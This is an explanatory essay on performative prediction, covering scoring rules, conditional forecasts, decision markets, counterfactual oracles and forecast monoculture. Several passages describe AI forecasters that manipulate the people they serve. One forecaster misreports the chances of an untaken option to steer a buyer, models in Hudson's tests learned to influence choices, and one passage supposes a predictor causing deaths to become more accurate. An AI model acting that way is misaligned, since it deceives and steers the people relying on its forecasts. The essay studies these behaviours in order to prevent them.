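Perturbations also need a lot of data, so Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first estimates the response and then optimises. At the port, the authority would publish random forecasts and fit a line through the resulting queues. Once it knew that the line starts at 10 days and falls by half a day for each predicted day, it could calculate the best forecast for any set of costs. For a model with many parameters, the developer deploys random versions and estimates how each parameter shifts the data. The developer then deploys a version with every parameter set to zero to collect data free of the model's influence.

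With d parameters, perturbations need about d²/Δ² observations to come within Δ of the lowest performative risk, while the two-stage method needs about d/Δ. For ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, that is a million observations for perturbations and a thousand for the two-stage method, leaving aside constants and smaller factors. The gap was similar in the credit-score simulation from the previous section. When the model's influence was weak, the two-stage method settled within a few thousand observations, while perturbations had not settled after a million. When the influence was very strong, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and perturbations failed despite extensive tuning.

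The simulation favoured the two-stage method because the simulated applicants responded linearly, as the method assumes. At the port where routing software diverts lorries above a 6-day cut-off, a fitted line could imply that some forecast would come true when none would. More data would not remove this error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report work by Lin and Zrnic (2024) showing that a wrong model of the response can still beat methods that assume no particular form, if data are scarce and the model is not too wrong.

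### Ruling out forecasts without trying them

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume less about the form of the response. Their method needs the loss and an upper limit on the sensitivity ε. It uses the fact that a deployment reveals a whole set of data, on which the developer can score every other model as well as the one in use. If L again limits how fast the loss can change with the data, then deploying θ confines the performative risk of any other model θ′ to the range

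Risk(θ′, D(θ)) ± Lε‖θ′ − θ‖.

The range is narrow for models close to θ and widens with distance. The developer can discard a model if the bottom of its range lies above the top of another's.

Suppose a port authority cares only about minimizing its forecast error, measured in days, and knows that ε is at most 0.5. It publishes a forecast of 8 days and sees a queue of 6, a miss of 2 days. Changing the forecast by 2 days would shift the queue by at most 1 day, so publishing 6 would miss by at most 1 day and publishing 10 would miss by at least 3. From this one trial, the authority can rule out every forecast below 2 or above 7.33, because each would miss by more than 1 day. A standard search method that recorded only the 2-day miss could not rule out any forecasts.

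The limit on ε has to be correct. If the authority believed that ε was at most 0.1, it would conclude from the same trial that publishing 6 would miss by at most 0.2 days and publishing 6.67 would miss by at least 0.53 days. It would therefore reject 6.67, the only forecast that comes true.

Experiments like these cost something, because the forecaster has to publish forecasts that may turn out badly. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the cost by regret, the total over all deployments of the performative risk above the lowest possible. After T deployments, ignoring constants and logarithms, their method keeps regret within

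√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

where d is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models come close to the best. Regret per deployment shrinks towards zero, so the method eventually finds a nearly optimal model. With weak influence only √T matters, and the search costs little more than ordinary sampling error. Otherwise progress can be very slow. The guaranteed gap between the final model and the best one shrinks as T^(−1/(d+2)), so at d = 10 halving it takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

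Better algorithms can reduce the number of deployments only so far. Farina and Perdomo proved a lower limit that applies even to finding a stable mixture. They constructed a response in which each deployment reveals just one slope of a hidden function. An algorithm that needed fewer deployments could also find the function's lowest point from fewer slopes than mathematicians have proved necessary.

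### Trading on the influence of a popular model

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, apply the idea of anticipating the response to market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell an asset and earn the difference between the two prices. Their price equation is

ds = ε(r − s)dt + σdW.

Here s is the market price and r is the valuation implied by the model that most market makers use. The price drifts towards r at a speed set by ε and also moves at random, by an amount that depends on σ. As before, ε measures the strength of influence, but here it is a speed rather than the sensitivity of a distribution map.

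Kleitsikas and colleagues study a popular model, published by Avellaneda and Stoikov in 2008, that protects market makers from holding too much of an asset. A market maker who holds q units sets the midpoint of its buying and selling prices γqσ²(T − t) below the market price, where γ is its aversion to risk, σ is the price's volatility and T − t is the time left in the session. That encourages others to buy. If many market makers do this at once, they push the price down, and a trader who knows the model can predict the fall. Kleitsikas and colleagues derive a rule for such a trader that takes account of the other market makers' holdings as well as the trader's own.

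They simulated three levels of risk aversion and 20 values of ε between 0 and 20, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The aware trader earned more than a follower of the popular model once ε exceeded about 4. Beyond that, its profits rose almost in proportion to ε, while the follower's fell. A rough calculation using the middle level of risk aversion suggests why the change comes near 4. If market makers hold one unit halfway through the session, the predictable push in each time step is 0.08, close to the typical random movement of 0.09. When the influence is weaker, noise mostly hides the push.

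The simulation is weak evidence about real markets, because the researchers built the influence into the price equation and chose ε themselves. Their "performative optimality" also differs from the optimality defined above. The aware trader responds optimally to price movements caused by other people's model, but the equation leaves out any effect of the trader's own trades. The trader behaves more like someone doing one round of retraining than like a Stackelberg leader. If many traders copied this strategy, prices would change again and the strategy would be out of date.

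Kleitsikas and colleagues propose a stable strategy to end this arms race. It replaces T − t in the popular model with (e^(ε(T−t)) − 1)/ε, which grows exponentially with the time remaining. With ε at 4, a market maker holding one unit halfway through the session would centre its quotes almost 10 million below a market price of 100. The formula is therefore useless at the values of ε where awareness starts to help. They leave open whether several aware traders would ever settle into stable strategies.

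### Making people predictable

The optimal model for the coin scored better by making tosses less random. When outcomes depend on people, a forecaster judged only on accuracy also scores better by making people easier to predict, whether or not that is good for them.

Miller and colleagues give an example in which the average outcome always equals the forecast and the spread of outcomes grows in proportion to it. In a hypothetical shop, sales follow this pattern because the shop stocks only what it expects to sell. Every forecasting model is stable, since each is right on average, but the error is smallest when the model forecasts no sales. The shop then stocks nothing and sells nothing, so the forecast is exactly right.

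*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives an extreme version of the objection. One proposal for keeping very capable AI systems safe is to have them only make predictions and never pursue goals of their own. But the paper observes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one", so such a system might still lower its error by making predictions that lead to people's deaths.

Steering can arise without anyone intending it. Fitting a model to fixed records doesn't reward it, but *Joint Scoring Rules* lists other routes, including competition between firms and a model that searches possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. A routine live test could also lead to steering. If a company tried both coin models on different tosses and kept the one with the smaller error, it would keep the one that exaggerates. About 14,000 forecasts from each model would be enough to distinguish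 the difference from chance, a small number for a large platform but a very large one for a port.

### Whose results count

Defenders of the second view can reply that the objective is at fault. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) discusses American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. Suppose the system gives a pupil a 30 per cent chance of graduating, the school provides a tutor, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The expected squared error is 0.41, against 0.21 if the school had done nothing, so judged on accuracy the tutor was a mistake. Kim and Perdomo contrast squared error with the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 if the pupil graduates and 0 otherwise. This loss depends only on the result, and the tutor cuts its expected value from 0.7 to 0.2.

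Kim and Perdomo also remove the need to choose an objective before training. They assume outcome performativity, meaning that a prediction or decision can change a person's outcome but not their recorded features. For example, a forecast about a pupil may affect whether they graduate, but not their past test scores. The developer then trains a model to estimate the chance of each outcome for each kind of person under each possible decision. Kim and Perdomo proved that a single, fairly simple model of this kind can give near-optimal decisions for each of many objectives, even contradictory ones, however complicated the real effect of decisions on outcomes is. They call such a model a performative omnipredictor.

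The learning method needs records of randomly assigned decisions. Collecting these for pupils could mean withholding tutors from some who need them. The assumption also excludes cases where people change their details to suit the model, as the simulated loan applicants did.

An omnipredictor can work out the best decision for each objective, but somebody still has to choose the objective. The port can publish only one forecast. Hauliers who want an accurate forecast would choose 6.67 days, the authority with the costs above would choose 7.33, and residents who only wanted fewer lorries would choose 10 or more. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender could add a penalty for high default rates to its loss, but the lender would decide the size of the penalty. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms with enough influence can steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

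A lender can also do harm without trying to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work from 2021 on decision rules that are optimal if every applicant games the system with perfect rationality. Under a broad range of other assumptions about applicants' behavior, these rules impose the largest "social burden", the cost to deserving applicants of being accepted. The lender's loss doesn't include this cost because the applicants bear it.

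A good objective doesn't make the forecast honest either. The port authority's forecast of 7.33 days is a day too high, and it works only while hauliers believe it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention 2024 research by Góis and colleagues that accounts for the trust a forecaster loses through inaccurate predictions, but the basic theory does not. Suppose hauliers notice the exaggeration and start subtracting a day. With the same costs, the authority's best forecast is now 7.67 days. Hauliers read it as 6.67, and the queue is 6.67 days, the same as under an honest forecast that they believed, but the authority's cost is 41 instead of 40. The authority also can't easily return to honest forecasts. If it published 6.67, hauliers would read 5.67, and the queue would grow to 7.17 days.

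## Forecast each course of action separately

The port authority's exaggerated forecast did harm because the authority used one number both to inform hauliers and to influence them. On the third view, a forecaster should only inform. Software at the port with the 6-day cut-off would forecast a queue of 4 days if officials divert lorries and 10 days if they don't. The officials would then decide whether to divert them. Nobody would have to write a penalty for queues into the software, and anyone who disliked the decision would know whom to ask.

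The strongest version of this view adds that the forecaster should not benefit more from one outcome than from another. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call such a forecaster "disinterested" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It may fully predict the effects of its own answers, as long as nobody trains or selects it for causing those effects.

### What a conditional forecast needs

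A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if somebody takes a given action. Suppose a retailer is ordering coffee for next week. An ordinary forecast of 80 packs per shop includes a guess about whether the retailer will promote the coffee. A conditional forecast gives two figures, 90 packs with a promotion and 60 without, and the retailer decides on the promotion before ordering.

Central banks forecast in a similar way. The Bank of England has long published inflation forecasts that assume interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. If such a forecast shows inflation falling well below the target, the bank has a reason to set lower rates than the markets expect. An unconditional forecast would be less useful, because a bank that reliably steers inflation to 2 per cent would nearly always forecast about 2 per cent, whatever rates were needed to get there.

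In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that conditioning on the action works under two conditions: the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden cause may affect both the action and the outcome. Each action then has the same consequences whatever the forecast, so exactly one conditional forecast is correct.

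Their example is a Covid forecast. Suppose a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many infections. Both forecasts are then wrong, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right. Both conditional forecasts are also correct for the port with the cut-off.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that a correct conditional forecast may not exist if the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the action taken, and nothing more is known about how.

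### Records shaped by earlier forecasts

Suppose the coffee sells 60 packs in a quiet week and 120 in a busy one, and a promotion adds 30. For two years the buyer has run a promotion whenever the software forecast a quiet week. In the records, promoted weeks average 90 packs and the others 120, so a model that only compared these averages would estimate that promotions cut sales by 30 packs.

Adding the old forecasts to the model removes the false conclusion but doesn't supply the missing evidence. The records contain no quiet week without a promotion and no busy week with one, so any forecast for those cases is guesswork. If the buyer had broken the rule in one week out of ten, picked at random, the records would cover all four cases.

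With records like that, the third view has an advantage over repeated retraining. Boeken and colleagues show that a flexible enough model needs fitting only once if every action has some chance of occurring and their condition holds. Further retraining leaves the model unchanged, however strongly the forecasts sway the buyer, because the forecasts change how often promotions happen but not what a promotion does.

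Without such records, a forecaster has to rely on knowledge from elsewhere. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-3.5, now an old model, to predict the returns on loans at interest rates the lending platform had not charged. Researchers can check such a model against loans at the rates actually charged, but they can't observe what the same borrowers would have repaid at other rates.

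### Proper scoring rules

A well-informed forecaster may still misreport its beliefs if its score rewards misreporting. A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty to a forecast based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

Squared error is strictly proper. Its expected value is still p(1 − p) + (p − f)², so a forecaster who believes that the chance p is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. The honest report is best here only because the report can't change p. In the biased coin example, the report could change p, and the forecaster got the lowest expected penalty by exaggerating.

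Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether another strictly proper rule would avoid the problem. Chan used two models of influence, in which p is the chance of the event if nobody forecasts it. In the drift model, the chance moves towards the forecast:

new chance = αf + (1 − α)p,

where α is the strength of the influence. In the reversion model, confident forecasts pull the chance towards a half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain:

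new chance = ½w + (1 − w)p, with w = 4(f − ½)².

Chan proved that in both models, no strictly proper rule makes p the best report unless p is 0, ½ or 1. In the drift model, for example, the best report under squared error is 0.675 when p is 0.6 and α is 0.3. If audits add an expected fine of (f − p)² for misreporting, the best report falls to about 0.62, and only an unlimited fine would bring it to 0.6.

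Chan's own remedy is to pay the forecaster a flat fee and fine misreporting. The forecaster then has no stake in the event, but the auditor needs some independent idea of the truth, and Chan says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Chan's standard of honesty is also questionable in the reversion model. If p is 0.8, announcing 0.8 lowers the chance to 0.69, so a forecaster Chan counts as honest publishes a number that the announcement itself makes wrong.

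Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the other standard, a forecast that comes true. They prove that under a broad range of randomly drawn response functions, the best-scoring report almost never meets it. They also limit how far off it can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, suppose that raising the forecast by one percentage point moves the chance by at most s points. The gap between the best-scoring report f and the chance it produces is then at most

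s × |f − ½|.

For the biased coin, s was 0.3 and the best forecast was 0.75, so the limit is 7.5 percentage points, which is exactly how much that forecast overstated the chance. With an s of 0.1, the gap can't exceed 5 points. If s is less than 1, the best forecast differs from the forecast that would have come true by at most the limit on the gap divided by 1 − s.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like, if they know a limit on s. The rule requires very uneven stakes, which grow exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near a half. They prove that no proper scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes. When the influence is small, the unavoidable gap grows at least in proportion to it.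 This result matters for purchasing, where demand can take many values.

In 948 simulated random responses with five possible outcomes, the average gap was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These results assume an expert that knows how its report affects the event and fully exploits that effect. Training on fixed records doesn't reward this behavior.

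### The option nobody takes

Conditional forecasts remove the forecaster's reward for changing the outcome of a given action, but create a reward for influencing which action the reader takes. Othman and Sandholm found this problem in 2010. Boeken and colleagues build on their example, as does Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*.

For example, suppose the coffee has a 50 per cent chance of selling out with a promotion and 25 per cent without, and the buyer will choose whichever option has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the buyer runs the promotion, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports a 20 per cent chance with a promotion, the buyer doesn't run it, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Because the promotion never happens, nobody discovers the lie. The forecaster's record would look excellent, since its forecasts for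 the chosen option would be accurate.

Othman and Sandholm proved that, for a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the buyer always picks the option that looks best.

### Randomised choice and weighted scores

A decision market has one betting market for each possible action. Traders forecast the result of each action, then the organiser picks one and cancels the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and B 80 per cent. A trader who believes that A's chance is 70 per cent earns a reward for correcting the forecast only if the manager hires A. The trader can therefore profit by lowering the market's forecast for B to below 70 per cent so that the manager hires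 A, even though B is the better choice.

Their remedy has two parts. The decision-maker gives every option some chance, and then divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the option that was picked. If option a has probability d(a) and the forecast for it has an expected score of s(a), the forecaster expects

Σ d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so influencing the choice gains nothing, and the forecaster does best by being honest about every option.

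Suppose the coffee buyer takes the option that looks best 95 per cent of the time and the other option 5 per cent of the time. An honest forecaster now expects a weighted penalty of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whichever option looks best. The 20 per cent lie raises it to 0.53. The remedy needs both the randomisation and the weights. With the same randomisation but no weights, the average penalty would be 0.25 for honesty and only 0.20 for the lie.

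Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy for every option if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. For the coffee buyer, this lowers the average chance of selling out only slightly, from 50 per cent to 48.75. But scores vary much more. If the buyer skips the promotion and the coffee sells out anyway, an honest forecaster's penalty is 0.5625 × 20, or 11.25, against about 0.26 in a normal week. Halving the chance of skipping the promotion doubles that penalty. In a market, the organiser's possible loss also grows without limit as that chance shrinks.

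Randomising is reasonable for coffee promotions but not for decisions about a hospital's only supplier of a drug. The weights must also be right, which requires knowing the probability of each action. Software that chooses its actions at random can record these probabilities, but a human buyer who sometimes ignores advice doesn't know them.

### Other ways to score the choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. Boeken and colleagues show that if the decision-maker pays the expert according to the result, plus a bonus for accuracy, the expert will recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, or the expert might recommend a worse but more predictable one. The decision-maker doesn't need to randomise, but somebody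 has to put a value on each outcome, and the expert now has a stake in the result.

Another of their methods removes the advantage of predictable options. The retailer tries the chosen option in n similar shops, finds that a share r of them sell out, and charges the forecaster

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term subtracts the part of the error that comes from chance, so on average the charge equals the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecaster's expected charge is therefore zero whichever option the buyer picks. But the lie about the promotion also has an expected charge of zero, so this rule removes the reason to lie without giving a reason to be honest about options nobody takes.

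*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having experts forecast a proxy instead, so that the decision-maker doesn't have to choose at random. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats randomisation, payment by result and proxies as interchangeable parts of one design. But the three differ greatly in cost, and a retailer that can randomise cheaply has little reason to use the other two.

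### Two forecasters scored against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids both randomising and valuing outcomes by using at least two forecasters. When there are two, each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. An event that is easier to predict raises both accuracies equally, so neither forecaster gains by pushing the buyer towards it.

Suppose two forecasters both falsely claim that the coffee has a 20 per cent chance of selling out with a promotion, and that the buyer believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster switches to the honest 50 per cent, the buyer runs the promotion. The honest forecaster then has a lower expected error than the other, 0.25 against 0.34, so the joint lie can't last.

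Hudson's proof generalises this argument. In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of zero. If one misreported its forecast for the option the buyer chooses, another could forecast that option honestly and expect more than zero. The buyer therefore takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proved that every scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum, if it favours no particular outcome, action or forecaster. Forecasts for the other options need not be exactly right, though a large enough error lets a rival gain by correcting it.

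The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In practice they may share a mistake, especially if they learned from the same records, and then none of them expects to gain by correcting it. Zero-sum scoring discourages dishonesty, but two forecasters misled by the old coffee records could both honestly report that promotions reduce sales.

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Ordinary models became more accurate about whichever action the user chose, but much less accurate across all the actions, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained with zero-sum scores became more accurate on both measures, and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. Two slightly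 different forecasts from the same model were enough, so a company might not need a second system. Hudson has not shown that any of this works on real data.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", a forecaster that answers as if nobody would read the answer. They were worried that a very capable AI might manipulate people through its answers.

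1. The oracle answers a question, such as what a company's profit will be.
2. With a small probability, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the result, and scores the oracle with a proper rule.
3. Otherwise the oracle gets a score of zero and is switched off, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the expected result if the answer stays hidden. The argument assumes that nobody can tamper with the scoring machine and that the machine can settle the question by itself. It also requires that people don't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, since reading the second answer would change the result.

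The main drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong for the people who do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on the ones people read. At the first port, the oracle would give the private forecast of 10 days, and publishing it would halve the queue. An official deciding whether to intervene could use that answer, but a haulier planning a journey couldn't.

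Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this objection in general terms: anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. Heitzig would rather forecast what happens after people read the answer. But there may then be several answers that would each come true if published, as with a feared bank run, so the forecaster in effect chooses the outcome by choosing which one to publish.

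Heitzig proposes reporting a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so the forecaster has nothing to choose. In simple cases, the range runs from the result without a forecast to the value that repeated correction would reach. For the company above, those are 6 and 10.5, if investors react to a range as they would to some figure inside it. Reporting a range is honest, but a buyer still has to order a specific number of packs.

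Bengio and colleagues let the forecaster model the effects of publishing each answer, but separate software with written, auditable rules chooses among self-fulfilling answers. In their design, developers keep the forecaster from favoring any outcome by training it on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it, or choosing between versions of it, based on what happens after release. Later results can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

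Bengio and colleagues' theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous forecaster. The limit is the largest share of dangerous forecasters at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, which are the more likely problem in ordering coffee. And under the training rule, a company could no longer try two models on live customers and keep the one with the smaller error.

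### How far the separation holds

Real decisions often have far more than two options. A retailer that can promote any combination of 20 products has 2²⁰ options, just over a million. Trying a different one each week would take about 20,000 years. Treating each product separately would miss how promotions affect each other, as when a promotion on one coffee takes sales from another. *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that a zero-sum contest can find the best option by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 comparisons here, though each comparison still needs forecasters who know what would happen.

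Grouping options shortens the list but restores some of the forecaster's influence. If "promote" covers every discount from 5 to 50 per cent, the forecast for it depends on which discount the buyer will choose, and the forecaster may be able to affect that choice.

Many of the options will also be new. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses simulators of real systems to test whether models can forecast how a system responds to changed conditions. The leading language models scored highest overall, but every model did much worse on novel futures than on replayed ones. These models are therefore weakest on options the company has never tried, for which a buyer most needs a conditional forecast.

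Simulation makes it possible to score forecasts for both branches. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) runs the same simulated world with and without a change, such as a government becoming a republic or gaining 500 gold, and compares a language model's forecasts with what happened. In a small control test with Claude Opus 4.5, the change in its scores seemed to come from the content of the condition and not just from the word "if". These were pilot runs, and a model that forecasts well in a game may not forecast the effects of a coffee promotion well.

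Other people's reactions are a problem only when they are reactions to the forecast rather than to the action. If a rival sees the promotion and cuts its own prices, the forecast should include that reaction. But suppose the coffee supplier sees the forecast of 90 packs and raises its price, and the retailer passes the increase on to shoppers. The forecast has then changed sales other than through the promotion, which breaks Boeken and colleagues' condition. The retailer could keep the forecast secret or make a separate forecast for each supplier price, though that would make the list longer.

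Firms and unions read a central bank's inflation forecast when they set prices and wages, so the forecast can affect inflation even if interest rates follow the stated path exactly. Investors also read it for hints about the bank's plans. If the forecast shows inflation below target on the interest rate path that markets expect, investors may conclude that rates will be lower, and the expected path then changes as soon as the bank publishes the forecast.

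The choice of which options and outcomes to include in a conditional forecast also influences the reader. A buyer who sees forecasts for a promotion and for no promotion may never consider a smaller pack. Showing the chance of selling out but not the profit can make the promotion look better than it is. No scoring rule described here penalises a forecaster for omitting an option, so someone else should be able to add options.

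Forecasting the reader's own choice is even riskier. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game in which they could take one box or two, and after each round they saw an AI's prediction of their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, fewer and fewer people took one, so its accuracy rose although its predictions never changed. Players also saw their results, so some may have responded more to those than to the prediction. Even so, a purchasing screen that shows buyers a forecast that they will probably run the promotion gives them a reason to run it that is unrelated to sales.

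## Limit how many decisions rest on the same forecast

The first three views advise individual forecasters. On the fourth view, a forecaster can follow all this advice and still contribute to a shortage or a crash, because the damage comes from many people acting on the same mistake at once. A shop's records show its own errors but not its competitors', so however carefully it tests its forecasts, it can't discover that everyone's errors match. Even a shop that knew this could do little alone, because if 99 others order too much, they overwhelm the factory whatever the hundredth does. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that somebody with authority over the whole market, such as an exchange or a regulator, has to limit how many people act the same way at once.

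### How shared errors add up

Suppose 100 shops order from one factory, each using its own forecast. Their errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 packs, which means that a typical order is wrong by about 10. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 100. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

variance of total orders = 100 × 100 = 10,000.

The square root of that is 100, so the factory's total is typically off by about 100 packs. If all the shops instead use one forecast and share its error, the total error is 100 times a single shop's:

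variance of total orders = 100² × 100 = 1,000,000.

The total is now typically off by 1,000 packs. Each shop is as accurate as before, but the factory must handle swings ten times as large.

Most real cases lie in between. If the errors of any two shops have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total for n shops is

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where σ is the standard deviation of one shop's error. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the typical error in the total from 100 packs to 330. Someone comparing two shops might not notice so weak a similarity, but 100 shops form 4,950 pairs, and every pair adds a little.

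### Better for each and worse for all

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, can do harm without panic or feedback. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human assessor or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

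Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, the average quality of the people they hire can be lower than if each had used its own assessor, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the assessors and is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. The result holds for several standard kinds of ranking error. When both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the runner-up from a list whose mistakes may already have misled the first, instead of a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. This happens when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the assessors, whereas a nearly perfect one would help both firms.

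The shops can fall into the same trap. Suppose a vendor offers a forecast that is typically off by 5 packs instead of 10. Each shop's cost is the square of its own error plus its share of the factory's bill for overtime and idle machines. That share is a thousandth of the square of the total error.

| What the other 99 shops use | Cost of using its own forecast | Cost of using the vendor's forecast |
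|---|---|---|
| Their own forecasts | 110 | 35 |
| The vendor's forecast | 345 | 275 |

Every shop is better off buying the vendor's forecast whatever the others do, so they all buy it. The cost to each shop then rises from 110 to 275, even though the forecast has halved its errors.

The first few customers do no harm, because a more accurate forecast also makes the total vary less. If m shops use the vendor's forecast, the average cost is 110 − 0.85m + 0.025m². The cost is lowest, at about 103, when 17 shops use the forecast. When more than 34 do, it rises above 110, the cost when none do. A cap on the vendor's share would therefore work better than a ban, but a regulator would need to know the actual costs and errors to set one. The values in this example are invented.

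The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have applied the argument to finance. Advanced AI is expensive to build and benefits from scale, so they expect a few companies to supply most financial firms with models and data. The financial firms would then see risks in similar ways and buy and sell at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to speed up crises. A system that predicts others will sell has a reason to sell first, so a crisis that once took days could be over in minutes or hours.

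### What variety costs

Forcing some shops to give up the best forecast makes their own forecasts worse, but the loss can be small, because using a handful of different models removes most of the error the shops share. Suppose ten vendors each supply ten shops with forecasts that are typically off by 7 packs, and the vendors' errors are independent. The average cost is then 98, lower than if every shop made its own forecast and far lower than if all of them used the single best one.

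But if the vendors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average cost is 319, which is worse than the monoculture, because the shops have given up accuracy for too little variety. A regulator that only counted vendors would miss this, since ten companies may train their models on the same data. To tell whether a market's forecasts are varied, somebody has to collect their errors and compare them.

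Traders are also sometimes right to move in the same direction. If a company has hidden its debts, everyone who finds out should sell its shares, and a rule that kept that information from some models would only leave their users with the losses. Supporters of limits can answer that they object to shared errors, not shared information. But while prices are falling, nobody can reliably tell which is the cause. This is a good reason to slow trading down, as most existing rules do, instead of telling firms which models to use.

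### Trading halts and price bands

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, works even when nobody knows why prices are falling. Under the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.12 and matching rules at other American exchanges, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The two shorter halts apply only before 3.25 pm. A halt gives people time to look for errors, and it gives buyers who disagree with the sellers time to arrive.

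The American Limit Up-Limit Down plan, introduced in response to the crash of May 2010, sets price bands for individual shares. It generally stops exchanges from trading a large company's shares more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. European Union law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a large, sudden price movement, but lets them set the exact thresholds. Supply chains have no central exchange that could halt orders, so any limits would have to be written into contracts or purchasing software.

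A trading halt can increase selling before it begins, because anyone who expects it has a reason to sell first. This selling brings the halt closer, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall in its main share index and closure for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it reached both again within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rules. In a mathematical model that Hui Chen and colleagues published in 2024, the prospect of a halt also lowers prices, and prices become more likely to reach the threshold as they approach it.

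Defenders of halts blame the narrow spacing of the Chinese thresholds. After the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would end trading for the day, so anyone who hadn't sold would have to wait until the next day. In America the next threshold is 6 points lower, and reaching it pauses trading for only another 15 minutes. American shares hit the 7 per cent threshold on four days in March 2020 and never reached 13 per cent, and the exchanges' review found little sign of a magnet effect. Four days is a small sample, and the exchanges were judging their own rules, but the comparison suggests that the spacing matters. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which could calculate how close a halt was and sell within milliseconds.

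### Limits on each firm's orders

Other rules apply to single firms. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to stop orders from reaching an exchange if they exceed preset credit limits or if their price or size suggests a mistake. The EU's more detailed Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which Britain carried over when it left the EU, requires firms that trade by algorithm to cap the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. A strategy must switch off after repeating a set number of times and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Each firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange.

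These controls suit a fault like the one at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, when its software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. They do much less about monoculture, because fifty firms with the same forecast can each stay within every limit while their combined orders move the price. American limits on commodity futures also restrict how much of the deliverable supply one trader can control as a contract nears delivery, but not how many traders can make the same bet.

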